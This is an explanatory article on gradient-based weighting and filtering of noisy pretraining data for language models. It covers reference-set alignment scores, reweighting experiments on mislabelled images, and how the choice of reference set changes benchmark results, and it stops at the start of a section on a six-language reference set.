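# Gradient-based weighting and filtering of noisy pretraining data: methods, costs and failure modes

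## Noisy training data and per-example gradients

Gradient-based data weighting is a method for training machine-learning models on data of uneven quality. For each training example, it estimates whether learning from that example would help or hurt the model on a small set of trusted data, then gives the example more influence, less, or none. Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018) developed the idea in *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning* for image classifiers trained on partly mislabeled pictures. Researchers have since applied it to large language models, whose training data is mostly text from the public web, far too much to check by hand.

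### From a batch of text to a parameter update

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training a language model. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe it as learning about language and the world by repeatedly predicting tokens in a very large body of text. A token is a word or part of a word. The model predicts each token from the ones before it, and training then adjusts the model to make the actual next token slightly more probable. This kind of training is called self-supervised because the text already contains the correct answers (Vassar course slides, 2025).

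The loss measures how badly the guesses went. Write $\theta$ for the model's parameters, the numbers (often billions of them) that training adjusts. For a sequence $z$ of $L$ tokens $x_1, \ldots, x_L$, Wang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *OPUS*, use the standard definition:

$$\text{loss}(z) = \frac{-\log p_1 - \log p_2 - \cdots - \log p_L}{L}$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that the model with parameters $\theta$ assigns to the token $x_i$, given the tokens before it. The loss would be zero if the model assigned probability 1 to every correct token, and about 4.6 if it assigned 1/100 to each.

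The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry is how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases slightly. Together the entries define an arrow, in a space with one dimension per parameter, that points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Training moves the parameters in the opposite direction.

Models train on many examples at once. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, used batches of roughly two million tokens in sequences of 2,048, so each step drew on about a thousand sequences. The loss of a batch is the average of the losses of its examples, as *Detailed Derivation of The Backpropagation Algorithm* (2026) sets out, and in its plainest form the update is

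$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \alpha \, \nabla J(\theta), \qquad J(\theta) = \frac{f_1(\theta) + f_2(\theta) + \cdots + f_n(\theta)}{n}$$

where $J$ is the loss of the batch, $f_i$ is the loss on example $i$, $n$ is the number of examples in the batch, $\nabla$ means "the gradient of" and $\alpha$ is the step size. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, a fact on which *Gradient Descent with Stochastic Subspaces via Persistence of Memory* (2026) rests its account of why training in small batches works at all. So every example in the batch has an arrow of its own, the per-example gradient, and the model moves against the mean of the arrows. A page of spam among a thousand decent pages enters that mean on the same terms as the rest. If its arrow happens to be very long, it shifts the mean more than they do.

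An "example" may be a fixed-length sequence or a whole document. Fan and Jaggi (2026), in *DAiSy*, compute one gradient score per document even where several documents share a sequence, because a document cut off halfway gives a less reliable score. In either case, ordinary training software sums the gradients as it goes and doesn't expose the individual ones. Goodfellow (2015) noted in *Efficient Per-Example Gradient Computations* that most frameworks of the time didn't support accessing them separately. Much of the engineering in this field goes into working around this limitation.

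### Kinds of noise

A noisy example is one that doesn't help the model learn what it is meant to learn, or that hinders it. This definition covers several different kinds of noise, and a method that detects one kind may be useless against another.

Many of the experiments use two public corpora, FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu. FineWeb contains 15 trillion tokens of English web text. Penedo and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face built it from 96 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and *UltraX* (2026) describes it as widely used for open pretraining. FineWeb-Edu is the 1.3-trillion-token subset that a classifier rated as highly educational.

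The crudest noise is text with no structure to learn. Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, trace garbled text to decoding errors, websites' defences against scrapers and the large number of unmaintained sites. They also point to nonsense in the Chinese text used to build the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens) of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, add hash codes, which are strings of digits and letters that belong in a software changelog but are unpredictable by design. Hash codes use only a small part of the vocabulary, and this matters because, in their experiments, random tokens from a pool of five made training collapse more often than random tokens from the full vocabulary of 200,000.

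Boilerplate and spam are more common, and they survive cleaning. *FinerWeb-10BT* (Henriksson, Tarkka and Ginter, 2025) examined what remained in FineWeb after language filtering, removal of duplicates and a set of hand-tuned rules. A language model, GPT-4o mini, labeled 328,472 lines from 20,000 documents. After some manual correction, about 86% of the lines counted as clean. Formatting debris and errors made up 4%, promotion and spam 2.2%, and menus and other navigation text 1%. These estimates are somewhat uncertain. Two people who checked a sample of 726 lines agreed with the labels reasonably well, with an average kappa of 0.70 (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance).

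Guo, Peng and colleagues (2026) give examples of noisy data in *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data*. One FineWeb page lists the codes and address of a bank branch in Rajasthan, followed immediately by an advertisement for easy credit. Another, for booking events at a casino in Sheffield, is missing its table and ends with unrelated boilerplate in several languages. Junk can also appear at the end of an otherwise good article, which is awkward for any method that gives a whole document a single score.

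The idea of a wrong label comes from research on classifiers, which learn to sort inputs into classes. Cordeiro and Carneiro (2020), in *A Survey on Deep Learning with Noisy Labels*, define a noisy label as one that differs from the example's true class. They distinguish three kinds of noise: errors that are equally likely to land on any class, errors between similar classes (a truck labelled as a car), and pictures whose true class is not on the list. Pretraining text has no separate labels, but Ru and colleagues treat next-token prediction as a classification task, with the preceding text as the input and the next token as the class. On that view, a fluent, well-formatted page whose only error is a single wrong token in the year of a battle resembles a mislabelled picture.

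Text can also be free of defects but irrelevant to the model's purpose. A Portuguese recipe, for example, will do little for a model whose developers care about English contract law. Ru and colleagues observe that in a multilingual corpus, text in one language may look like noise relative to text in another.

The remaining case is planted text, which somebody adds to the data to give the model a behaviour its developers do not want. Ren and colleagues mention such "dataset poisoning" once, as something others had shown to be possible, but their own experiments deal with wrong labels and unbalanced classes. Planted text need not look like ordinary noise, because whoever writes it has a strong incentive to make it look like good text.

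### Noisy relative to what

Which data counts as noisy depends on what the model is for. Henriksson and colleagues concede that there is no universal standard of high-quality data. They count continuous, human-written English from the main part of a page as clean, and therefore classify program code as low-quality, although a company building a coding assistant would want to keep it. Penedo and colleagues found a similar dependence on purpose when they compared models trained on their two corpora. The FineWeb-Edu model was better at predicting Wikipedia, academic papers and program code, while the plain FineWeb model was better at predicting broad web text and forums such as Reddit and 4chan.

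Ren and colleagues argue that correcting a flawed training set is "inherently ill-defined" unless somebody specifies the data on which the model has to do well. "Noisy" therefore always means "noisy with respect to a stated target", and a method described as needing no target usually has one implicit in its rules.

### Why the loss is not enough

Loss is the easiest signal to obtain about an example, because training already computes it. But two long-standing practices rely on opposite interpretations of it.

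The "small-loss trick" treats a high loss as a sign of a likely error. Cordeiro and Carneiro explain that neural networks learn easy patterns first and memorise wrong labels later, so the examples that a half-trained network still gets badly wrong are suspect. *How Much Noise Can BERT Handle?* (2026) applies the trick to a dataset of sentences with difficulty labels. On each of five passes through the data, it sets aside the quarter of the examples with the highest loss, and it treats sentences that are repeatedly in that quarter as noisy.

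Hard-example mining does the reverse and trains more on examples with a high loss. Ren and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which must learn to recognise ambulances. Ambulances are rare in the training images, so they get a high loss. But mislabelled cars can get a high loss too, so hard-example mining may train more on the wrong labels, while the small-loss trick may discard the ambulances. Cordeiro and Carneiro also report that hard examples with correct labels behave like noisy ones under the small-loss trick, and that some noisy examples look clean. In web text, the corresponding risk is losing useful rare documents, which Guo and colleagues raise about automated filters in general. A low loss is also weak evidence that text is useful, because a model can predict a cookie notice almost perfectly after seeing it ten thousand times.

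*Data filtering methods for training language models* (2026) compares two better detectors of wrong labels, but neither fits pretraining well. Confident Learning flags an example when a model trained on the other examples confidently predicts a different class. Language models often make confident wrong guesses about the next token, even in good prose. Dataset Cartography flags examples that a model keeps failing to learn over several passes, but a pretraining run typically goes through its data only once or a few times, which leaves little history of repeated failure.

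### Comparing gradients with a reference set

The loss measures how wrong the model is on an example. The gradient gives the direction in which training on that example would move the model's parameters, which the loss does not. Using this information requires a measure of how closely the directions of two gradients agree.

In a model with only two parameters, each gradient can be drawn as an arrow on a sheet of paper. The inner product of the arrows $(a_1, a_2)$ and $(b_1, b_2)$ is $a_1 b_1 + a_2 b_2$. Geometrically, it is the length of one arrow times the length of the other's projection onto it, with a minus sign if the projection points the opposite way. The cosine is the inner product divided by the lengths of both arrows, so it depends only on the angle between them. It is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

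Suppose the trusted data gives the gradient $(3, 4)$, which has length 5. An example with gradient $(4, 3)$ has an inner product of 24 with it and a cosine of 0.96, so the two point in nearly the same direction. For $(4, -3)$ both measures are zero, and for $(-3, -4)$ they are −25 and −1. If the first example's gradient were ten times longer, $(40, 30)$, the inner product would rise to 240 but the cosine would stay at 0.96. An example with a larger gradient can therefore count for more under the inner product, but not under the cosine. The definitions are the same for a real model, except that the sum has billions of terms instead of two.

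The reference set is a small, trusted dataset that represents what the model should do well on. (Ren and colleagues call it the "validation set", Fan and Jaggi the "target", and Wang and colleagues the "proxy".) The reference gradient is the average gradient of the loss over this set. The central idea is to compare each training example's gradient with the reference gradient, and the inner product or cosine of the two is the example's alignment score. If the two gradients point in similar directions, a small step that lowers the loss on the example should also lower the loss on the reference set, so the example should get more weight. If they point in opposite directions, that step would raise the reference loss, so the example should get less weight or none.

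The reference set can be tiny compared with the corpus. In one set of runs, Fan and Jaggi used 721 documents from FineWeb-Edu to steer training on 33.6 billion tokens, and the selection all but eliminated shop filler and spam pages written to climb search rankings. When the reference set was questions from reasoning benchmarks, the selected text leaned towards science and, less obviously, towards food and marketing. When it was 976 documents spread evenly over FineWeb's topics, the selected text looked much like the corpus as a whole, and the models did no better than models trained on random documents, because the reference set represented what random text already provides.

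A correctly labelled ambulance and a mislabelled car may have the same high loss, but their gradients differ. If the reference set contains some ambulances, only the correctly labelled ambulance's gradient should align with the reference gradient. If it contains none, the ambulance may score no better than the mislabelled car. Gradient scores can therefore distinguish rare examples from mislabelled ones only to the extent that the reference set includes the relevant rare cases.

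### Weights, filters and timing

Training can use an example's score to down-weight it, which reduces its contribution to the update, or to filter it out. Ren and colleagues do both by setting every negative weight to zero and rescaling the others to sum to one. According to Cordeiro and Carneiro, weighting still extracts something from a noisy example, but good weights are hard to set without a clean auxiliary dataset. The choice hardly matters for a page of hash codes, but it matters for the page with the wrong year, because filtering also discards the page's correct content.

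Documents can be scored before or during training. Wang and colleagues call selection static if it scores the whole corpus once, before training, and keeps the documents that pass a threshold, as was done for FineWeb-Edu. Selection is dynamic if, at each step, the current model is used to score a pool of candidates and then trained on the best. The timing matters more for gradients than for most scores, because a gradient depends on the current parameters. A page that explains fractions may help a model a lot early in training and very little once the model can do fractions. Dynamic scoring can follow that change, but Fan and Jaggi point out that scoring a document directly takes as much compute as training on it.

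Gradient methods are compared with two baselines that need much less compute. Uniform sampling draws training examples at random from the corpus. Embedding similarity uses a separate model to turn each document into a fixed list of numbers, called an embedding, and ranks documents by how close their embeddings are to those of the reference set. Fan and Jaggi use 768 numbers per document and take the cosine with the reference set's average. Beating uniform sampling shows that choosing data helped, but a gradient method must also beat embedding similarity before there is reason to think that the gradients did more than pick documents that resemble the reference set.

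## Weighting examples by agreement with a clean gradient

The alignment score comes from a short calculation. Suppose training takes one step on a single example $i$. How much does that step change the loss on the reference set? Write $g_i$ for the example's gradient, $R(\theta)$ for the reference loss (the average loss over the reference set) and $g_{\text{ref}}$ for the gradient of $R$. The step moves the parameters from $\theta$ to

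$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha\, g_i$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size, also known as the learning rate. Over a short enough distance the reference loss behaves like an even slope, so its change is roughly the slope times the displacement:

$$R(\theta') - R(\theta) \;\approx\; g_{\text{ref}} \cdot (\theta' - \theta) \;=\; -\alpha\, (g_{\text{ref}} \cdot g_i)$$

This is a first-order Taylor expansion, known in this field as the one-step approximation. Its inner product is the alignment score, so a positive score predicts a fall in the reference loss.

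The table below shows the scores of four candidate examples for a model with two parameters, a reference gradient of $(2, 1)$ and a learning rate of 0.1. The last column shows the scores after setting negative ones to zero and dividing the others by their sum.

| Gradient of the candidate | Inner product with (2, 1) | Predicted change in reference loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 3 | −0.3 | 0.75 |
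| (0.5, 0) | 1 | −0.1 | 0.25 |
| (−1, 0.5) | −1.5 | +0.15 | 0 |
| (−1, 2) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The predicted fall in reference loss is 0.25 for the weighted update and about 0.06 for an ordinary update, which gives each of the four examples a weight of a quarter.

The last candidate has the longest gradient of the four but scores zero because its gradient is perpendicular to the reference gradient. A training step on it would change the model more than a step on any of the others, but in a direction that the reference set does not measure. This matters when somebody deliberately plants text in the training data.

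The predicted effect of zero for the last candidate is also only approximate, because real loss surfaces curve. If the slope of the reference loss grows by 1 for every unit of distance, in every direction, the next term of the expansion adds half the squared length of the step to the loss. That is 0.025 for the last candidate, so its step slightly increases the reference loss. For the first candidate it is 0.01, against a predicted gain of 0.3. The error grows with the square of the learning rate, while the prediction grows in proportion to it, so the approximation is best for small steps.

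### One training step with learned weights

Ren and colleagues, with whom this way of weighting examples began, start from a more ambitious goal: a set of weights such that a model trained to the end on the weighted examples has the lowest possible reference loss. Finding those weights directly would take a complete training run for every set of weights tried. They settle for weights that help at the current step, and compute new ones for every batch:

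1. Draw a batch of training examples and a batch of reference examples.
2. Give each training example a trial weight of zero.
3. Take a virtual step on the weighted training loss. With every weight at zero the parameters stay where they are, but the software keeps the formula that links their new position to the trial weights.
4. Compute the reference loss at the virtual position.
5. Differentiate that loss with respect to each trial weight. For example $i$ the result is $-\alpha\,(g_{\text{ref}} \cdot g_i)$, the predicted change derived above.
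6. Flip the signs, and set anything negative to zero.
7. Divide by the total, so that the weights sum to one.
8. Go back to the original parameters and take the real step with these weights.

Step 6 clips negative weights to zero because they would train the model to do worse on those examples, which tends to make training unstable. The division in step 7 keeps the real step at its usual size and cancels the learning rate out of the weights, so only the relative scores within a batch matter. If 99 pages in a batch of 100 score below zero and one scores barely above it, that one page gets all the weight. If none scores above zero, all the weights stay at zero and the model learns nothing from the batch. The method doesn't keep weights between batches, so an example that scored badly earlier starts again from zero.

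Ren and colleagues also show that, in a simple feed-forward network, the inner product is a sum over layers. Each layer contributes the similarity between the training and reference examples' inputs to that layer, multiplied by the similarity between their error signals at its output. A photograph of an ambulance labelled "car" has inputs similar to those of a correctly labelled ambulance in the reference set, but its error signal points in the opposite direction, so the product is negative. A picture of a frog has inputs unlike those of the reference ambulance, so it scores near zero whatever its label.

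The procedure makes training take about three times as long. It runs a forward and backward pass on both the training batch and the reference batch, then a backward pass through the earlier backward pass to reach the trial weights, and then another backward pass for the real step. Later methods compute the same inner products with far less computation.

The method also has a convergence guarantee. The reference loss never rises from one step to the next if the loss is smooth enough, the gradients are bounded and the learning rate is small. The proof assumes plain gradient descent and leaves out the division in step 7. The guarantee covers only the reference loss and does not extend to new data.

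*DataFlex* (2026), a software framework for choosing data during language-model training, describes the method as foundational work built for classification at moderate scale. The derivation has carried over to pretraining. Wang and colleagues start from the same expansion of the reference loss, but replace the raw gradient with the update the optimiser would actually make. Like the original method, theirs has the separate weakness of looking only one step ahead.

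### The tests on mislabelled pictures

Ren and colleagues tested the method mainly on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. They corrupted 40% of the training labels in one of two ways. In the uniform condition a wrong label could be any other class, and the reference set held 1,000 clean images. In the background condition every wrong label was the same "background" class, as happens when annotators overlook an object, and the reference set held ten clean images per class. Since the other methods made no use of clean images, the researchers also gave most of them a round of fine-tuning, meaning some further training, on the same clean images. The main results, in per cent of test images classified correctly, are averages over five random corruptions:

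| Training method | Uniform, CIFAR-10 | Uniform, CIFAR-100 | Background, CIFAR-10 | Background, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.97 | 50.66 | 59.54 | 37.82 |
| Ordinary, then fine-tuning | 78.66 | 54.52 | 82.82 | 54.23 |
| Ordinary, stopped early, then fine-tuning | – | – | 85.19 | 55.22 |
| Random weights | 86.06 | 58.01 | 69.51 | 36.56 |
| Random weights, then fine-tuning | 86.55 | 58.54 | – | – |
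| Gradient-based weights | 86.92 | 61.34 | 86.73 | 59.30 |

The row for random weights is the most informative. At each step, the program drew a number for each example from a normal distribution centred on zero, set the negative numbers to zero and rescaled the rest. This dropped about half of each batch, regardless of which labels were wrong. On CIFAR-10 with uniform noise, random weights reached 86.06% accuracy, against 86.92% for the gradient method. They recovered 18 of the 19 points that the gradient method gained over ordinary training. After fine-tuning on the clean images, the gap between random weights and the gradient method shrank to 0.37 points, and the 95% confidence intervals overlapped.

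This surprised Ren and colleagues, who suggest that random example weights act as a strong regulariser that stops a network from memorising individual examples. Their suggestion fits the way they made the noise. In each class, 60% of the images keep the right label, while each of the nine wrong labels gets about 4%, so a network that cannot memorise single images will learn the majority label, which is correct. The headline result on CIFAR-10 is therefore very weak evidence that the gradients identified the mislabelled images. Almost any disturbance of the example weights might have done nearly as well, so beating ordinary training alone is a weak test of a reweighting method.

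The method does better in the other columns. On CIFAR-100 with uniform noise, it beats fine-tuned random weights by 2.8 points, and the intervals do not overlap. In the background condition, random weights do much worse, but they were not fine-tuned, so the 17-point gap on CIFAR-10 reflects both the use of gradients and access to clean images. A fairer baseline is ordinary training, stopped early and then fine-tuned, which the gradient method beats by 1.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.1 on CIFAR-100. These gains are real but modest, and they required three times the training compute.

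More direct evidence comes from a test in which the researchers used a half-trained model to compute weights for a batch of images it had never seen. Most of the mislabelled images got a weight of zero. In another test, on 5,000 images of handwritten fours and nines with a balanced reference set of ten, the error rate rose by only about 2% when nines outnumbered fours 200 to 1. Random weights did not give comparable protection. Patil, Boardley and colleagues (2024), in *Reimplementation of Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, also found a benefit for unbalanced classes but did not test wrong labels.

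Ren and colleagues varied the number of clean images on CIFAR-10, with the labels of 40% of the data flipped to a single class. Using just 15 in total lowered accuracy by only about 2%, and using more than 100 brought no further gain. Fine-tuning needed around 1,000 to match the method. They conclude that the clean set works more like a regulariser than like a source of training data. But errors that always go to the same class may be unusually easy to capture with a few examples, and the experiment did not vary the size of the clean set under uniform noise. The result does not establish that 15 documents could represent everything a language model should do well on.

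Random weights do not always do so well. Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Every Batch Is Its Own Validation Set*, fine-tuned language models on four tasks and kept 64 of every 128 candidate examples. With Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, training on all 128 scored 54.2% on average, and training on a random half scored 52.6%. GREATS, which picks examples by the same kind of first-order estimate of the reference loss, scored 54.6%. Choosing by gradient therefore more than made up for discarding half the data, though the gain over using everything was only 0.4 points. The paper's own method scored 56.5% without a reference set. It compares each example's gradient with those of the other examples in the batch, which can work as long as most of the batch is sound.

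### Learning a weighting function

*Meta-Weight-Net* (Shu, Xie and colleagues, 2019) keeps the virtual step but uses it to train a second, small network that weights the examples, instead of computing a fresh weight for each one. The network has one hidden layer of 100 units and maps the loss on an example to a weight between 0 and 1. After each virtual step, the procedure raises the network's output for examples whose gradients agree with the reference gradient and lowers it for those whose gradients conflict. Gradient agreement therefore affects the weights only through the network's training.

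In experiments, the learned function treated high losses differently depending on the data, which helps explain the old dispute over whether a high loss marks an error or a valuable rare case. It gave high-loss examples more weight when classes were unbalanced and less when 40% of labels were wrong. On Clothing1M, a million pictures from shopping sites with error-prone labels taken from the sellers' text, the weight first rose with the loss and then fell, so moderately hard examples counted most. Because the function must give examples with the same loss the same weight, it cannot separate a rare ambulance from a mislabelled car if the model does equally badly on both.

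With 40% uniform noise, Meta-Weight-Net reached 89.27% on CIFAR-10 and 67.73% on CIFAR-100, compared with 86.92% and 60.79% for the older method. Shu and colleagues attribute the difference to stability. They tracked ten mislabelled images through training and found that the older method's weights kept changing sharply between passes, while their own method's weights stabilised. However, their comparison omits random weights, which had reached 86.06% on CIFAR-10 the year before with the same type of network and the same noise. That result would have beaten seven of the eleven alternatives they compared on CIFAR-10.

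They also measured how reweighting affects accuracy when the labels are clean. On clean CIFAR-10, ordinary training scored 95.60%, Meta-Weight-Net 94.52% and the older method 92.38%. On clean CIFAR-100, the older method scored 72.99%, against 79.95% for ordinary training. Ren and colleagues had called their own shortfall on clean data slight and attributed it to the reference set being a small and imperfect sample of the full dataset. In pretraining, where most of the text left after cleaning is usable, the harm from reweighting good data could easily outweigh the benefit on bad data.

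A later paper, *Do We Really Need Gold Samples for Sample Weighting Under Label Noise?* (2021), questions whether the reference set has to be clean. It finds analytically that if the reference loss is mean absolute error, mislabelled reference examples give the same expected gradient direction as clean ones.

### Why the signal fades

None of this explains when gradient weights separate good examples from bad ones, or for how long. Zhang, Holtz and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels*, give a mathematical account for a simplified case. There are two classes, with labels $+1$ and $-1$, and the loss is half the squared difference between the network's output $F(x)$ and the label $y$. Call that difference the residual, $u = F(x) - y$. The gradient of the loss is then the residual times the gradient of the output, so the inner product for training example $i$ is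 proportional to

$$u_i \sum_j K(x_i, x_j)\, u_j$$

where $j$ runs over the reference examples and $K$ is the inner product of the two output gradients. $K$ is large when the network treats two inputs alike. The analysis assumes that it is positive for inputs that truly belong to the same class and negative for inputs that do not.

In the alignment phase, at the start of training, the network outputs zero for every example, so each residual is the label with its sign reversed. Suppose example $i$ belongs to class $+1$ and is correctly labelled, so its residual is $-1$. A reference example from the same class contributes $(-1)$ times a positive $K$ times $(-1)$, and one from the other class contributes $(-1)$ times a negative $K$ times $(+1)$. Both products are positive. If example $i$ is mislabelled, both are negative. All reference examples therefore push the weight of example $i$ in the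 same direction, and the weights of correctly labelled examples rise to 1 while those of mislabelled examples fall to 0. This takes fewer steps when there are more reference examples or when $K$ separates the classes by a wider margin.

In the filtering phase that follows, the mislabelled examples stay at zero weight, so the network learns only from the correct ones and its residuals on the reference set steadily shrink.

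That success undermines the filter. The score contains the reference residuals as a factor, so when they shrink to a hundredth of their original size, the signal does too. The errors from the first-order approximation and the network's finite width do not shrink with it. Once the signal is smaller than these errors, the weights start to drift, and mislabelled examples can regain some weight. Even a small weight may do damage at this point, because the network now predicts the true class. Its residual is close to zero on a correct example and about 2 on a mislabelled one, whose gradient is correspondingly large.

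The theorem is weaker than this account suggests, because for the late phase it states only that filtering is no longer guaranteed. In the accompanying experiment, on a two-class set of handwritten digits, the weights of mislabelled examples moved slightly and slowly away from zero. The proof also requires a very wide, fully connected network, whose $K$ barely changes during training, as well as a small learning rate and a step size for the weights that grows as the learning rate shrinks. It applies to a version of the method in which each example keeps its weight from one step to the next. In the 2018 procedure, the weights start afresh at each step and always sum to one, so a faded signal would not produce small weights. Dividing by the total would amplify any remaining differences, including errors, though this is an inference from the algebra and was not tested in these papers.

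Larger experiments provide some evidence of late failure. Zhang and colleagues trained Meta-Weight-Net on CIFAR-10 with half the labels wrong. Its accuracy was 85.6% at its best epoch (pass through the data) and 74.5% at the last. With 20% of labels wrong, it fell from 91.2% to 85.8%. These results are consistent with the theory, but Meta-Weight-Net could also have failed for another reason. Once a network has memorised a wrong label, its loss on that example is low, so a function that gives more weight to examples with low loss will give that example a high weight. Ren and colleagues saw no late decline under background noise and found early stopping unnecessary.

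The proposed remedy removes the fading factor. Zhang and colleagues score an example by how closely its activity in the network's next-to-last layer matches that of the reference images, and by whether the labels agree. Neither measure vanishes as the reference loss falls. This method reached 87.0% with half the labels wrong and 92.3% with 20% wrong. A variant using output gradients instead of layer activity did slightly worse on CIFAR-10 and about equally well on CIFAR-100. In this setting, most of the benefit seems to come from a good similarity measure and a trustworthy label, with gradients adding little. Web text has no separate labels to check, so the method doesn't transfer directly.

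### What carries over to pretraining

The analysis concerns networks that can fit their reference set almost perfectly, so applying the three phases to pretraining is an inference. A language model cannot fit its reference set this closely, because the next word of a text is often unpredictable even in principle, and its loss levels off well above zero.

A high reference loss doesn't guarantee that the signal lasts. The score depends on the reference gradient, which averages zero at the minimum of the reference loss, however high that minimum is. A pretraining run that goes through its corpus about once, and never trains on the reference documents, probably stops well short of that minimum, so the signal should fade less than in a classifier that sees the same pictures over a hundred times. It could still become small relative to sampling error, since in practice each step estimates the reference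 gradient from very few documents (Wang and colleagues use eight sequences).

Conflict among the reference documents could also shorten the average gradient. *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) cites work by Mircea and colleagues, who attribute slow progress in language models to "zero-sum learning", in which reducing the loss on some examples raises it on others. If that happens within the reference set, the documents' gradients partly cancel, and the average reflects little of any one document's gradient even though the model still has much to learn from each.

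*Mechanisms of Width Scaling in Normalized Residual Networks* (2026), however, found that for the narrower of two models, averaged training and test gradients pointed in conflicting directions less often as pretraining went on, at least over a short stretch. The rate fell from about 0.15% after one billion tokens to about 0.03% after nine billion. But agreement between averages could improve even while the scores of individual pages became less useful for separating good text from bad.

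## Choosing the clean reference set

Gradient scores depend on the reference set, so whoever chooses that set decides what counts as noise. For example, a page of product listings counts as noise if the reference set consists of school science questions, but as useful data if the set consists of other product listings.

### What goes into the set

Developers can build the reference set from benchmarks. Fan and Jaggi took questions from five benchmarks of school science and everyday reasoning and wrote each one out with its correct answer. They used only the training questions and kept the test questions for evaluation. Using benchmark questions ties the score directly to the results developers report, but these questions look very little like web pages.

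A set of highly rated documents avoids that mismatch. Fan and Jaggi used FineWeb-Edu pages that the dataset's classifier had scored at least 4 out of 5 for educational quality. They also grouped FineWeb's documents into 16 topics by embedding and tried a set sampled evenly across them. This set doesn't exactly match the corpus's topic proportions, because the largest topic has more than twice as many documents as the smallest.

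Wang and colleagues combine two of these ideas in Bench-Proxy, the reference set for their method OPUS. It consists of ordinary corpus documents that resemble benchmark questions:

1. A fixed text-embedding model converts every benchmark validation question and every corpus document into an embedding.
2. Each document gets the cosine with its closest question as its relevance score, so it needs to resemble only one question to score well.
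3. The highest-scoring documents go into the pool until it holds 30 million tokens.
4. At each training step, the software draws eight sequences from the pool and averages their gradients.

Wang and colleagues argue that randomly held-out text gives a steady gradient but often misses what the benchmarks test. They say raw benchmark questions have the opposite problem, differing so much from web text that their gradients are noisy and the ranking of candidates becomes unstable. This is plausible, since part of a half-trained model's gradient on a quiz question presumably comes from the unfamiliar layout rather than the science.

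Their evidence for Bench-Proxy is weak, however. They trained GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) on 30 billion tokens of FineWeb and averaged its accuracy over ten benchmarks. Random selection scored 40.29%, OPUS with a standard reference set 41.03%, and OPUS with Bench-Proxy 41.75%. Bench-Proxy's advantage over the standard set comes entirely from WSC, a two-choice test of what a pronoun refers to. Bench-Proxy scored 48.08% on WSC and the standard set 37.50%, both below the 50% expected from guessing. On the other nine benchmarks, the standard set averaged higher, at 41.42% against 41.05%.

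The comparison also has no run with raw benchmark questions, so it doesn't test the claim that such questions destabilise the ranking. Fan and Jaggi used raw questions with good results, but they averaged the gradient over the whole reference set instead of over eight sequences, which makes the gradient much less noisy.

### What each choice does to the model

Fan and Jaggi trained models of 124 million and 720 million parameters with different reference sets. A small linear model predicted each document's gradient score from its embedding, so the results depend on that predictor as well as on the set. They also varied the size of the candidate window, which is the pool of text scored before each update. Its size is given as a multiple of the training batch, so a window of 4 keeps about 1/4 of the text and a window of 64 keeps about 1/64.

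These results are for the smaller model. FineWeb loss is measured on held-out ordinary web text, and accuracy is averaged over eight benchmarks, including the five that supplied the questions.

| Reference set | Window | FineWeb loss | Accuracy (%) | LAMBADA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (uniform sampling) | – | 2.887 | 43.22 | 33.77 |
| Benchmark questions | 4 | 3.001 | 45.15 | 35.90 |
| Benchmark questions | 16 | 3.163 | 46.93 | 34.62 |
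| Benchmark questions | 64 | 3.278 | 48.52 | 30.72 |
| Highly rated FineWeb-Edu pages | 4 | 2.997 | 45.00 | 34.08 |
| Highly rated FineWeb-Edu pages | 16 | 3.110 | 45.34 | 28.45 |
| Highly rated FineWeb-Edu pages | 64 | 3.166 | 46.47 | 28.16 |
| Even sample of FineWeb topics | 4 | 2.900 | 43.55 | 34.43 |
| Even sample of FineWeb topics | 16 | 2.906 | 42.73 | 33.61 |
| Even sample of FineWeb topics | 64 | 2.920 | 43.08 | 33.11 |

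With the FineWeb-Edu set, tighter selection raised benchmark accuracy but made the model worse at predicting ordinary web text. At a window of 64, the FineWeb loss was 0.279 higher than under uniform sampling, so the model typically gave the correct next token about a quarter less probability. The larger model's accuracy also rose, from 49.01% under uniform sampling to 51.68% at a window of 4 and 52.88% at 16, while its FineWeb loss rose from 2.590 to 2.715 and 2.821.

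The smaller model got better at the kind of text in the reference set, at the expense of other kinds, rather than just fitting the particular reference documents. Its loss on FineWeb-Edu pages outside the reference set fell from 2.862 to 2.544 at the widest window.

Selecting data with either reference set can lower scores on LAMBADA, which supplied no questions to the reference set and asks for the last word of a passage that can be predicted only from the whole passage. With benchmark questions as the reference, both the smaller and larger models beat uniform sampling on LAMBADA at windows of 4 and 16 but fell below it at 64. The larger model scored 46.63%, 45.10% and 37.61% at the three windows, against 42.87% for uniform sampling. With the FineWeb-Edu set, both models were already well below uniform sampling at 16. That set did more damage to this task than the benchmark questions did,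 although good general web pages seem broader than quiz questions. The average over eight benchmarks hides the loss, because most of them test the kind of knowledge that both sets favour.

The even sample of FineWeb gave no gain. Accuracy stayed within half a point of uniform sampling, and the FineWeb loss was slightly worse at every window. Fan and Jaggi trained each model only once, so differences this small could be due to chance.

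A narrow reference set can even hurt performance on the task it represents. *Refreshing Less, Selecting Better* (2026) describes choosing 1,000 fine-tuning examples from a mixture of GSM8K (school arithmetic problems) and Dolly (general instructions). Taking the highest-scoring examples produced 1,000 GSM8K problems of similar length and no Dolly examples. The model trained on them had the lowest training loss of those compared, but also the lowest test accuracy. It solved 26.3% of GSM8K's test problems, compared with 38.9% for a model trained on randomly chosen examples. Forcing the selection to include different strata of the data raised accuracy above that of random selection. The highest-scoring examples were near-repetitions of one sort of problem, and a model learns little from such examples after the first few.

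### A balanced set in six languages

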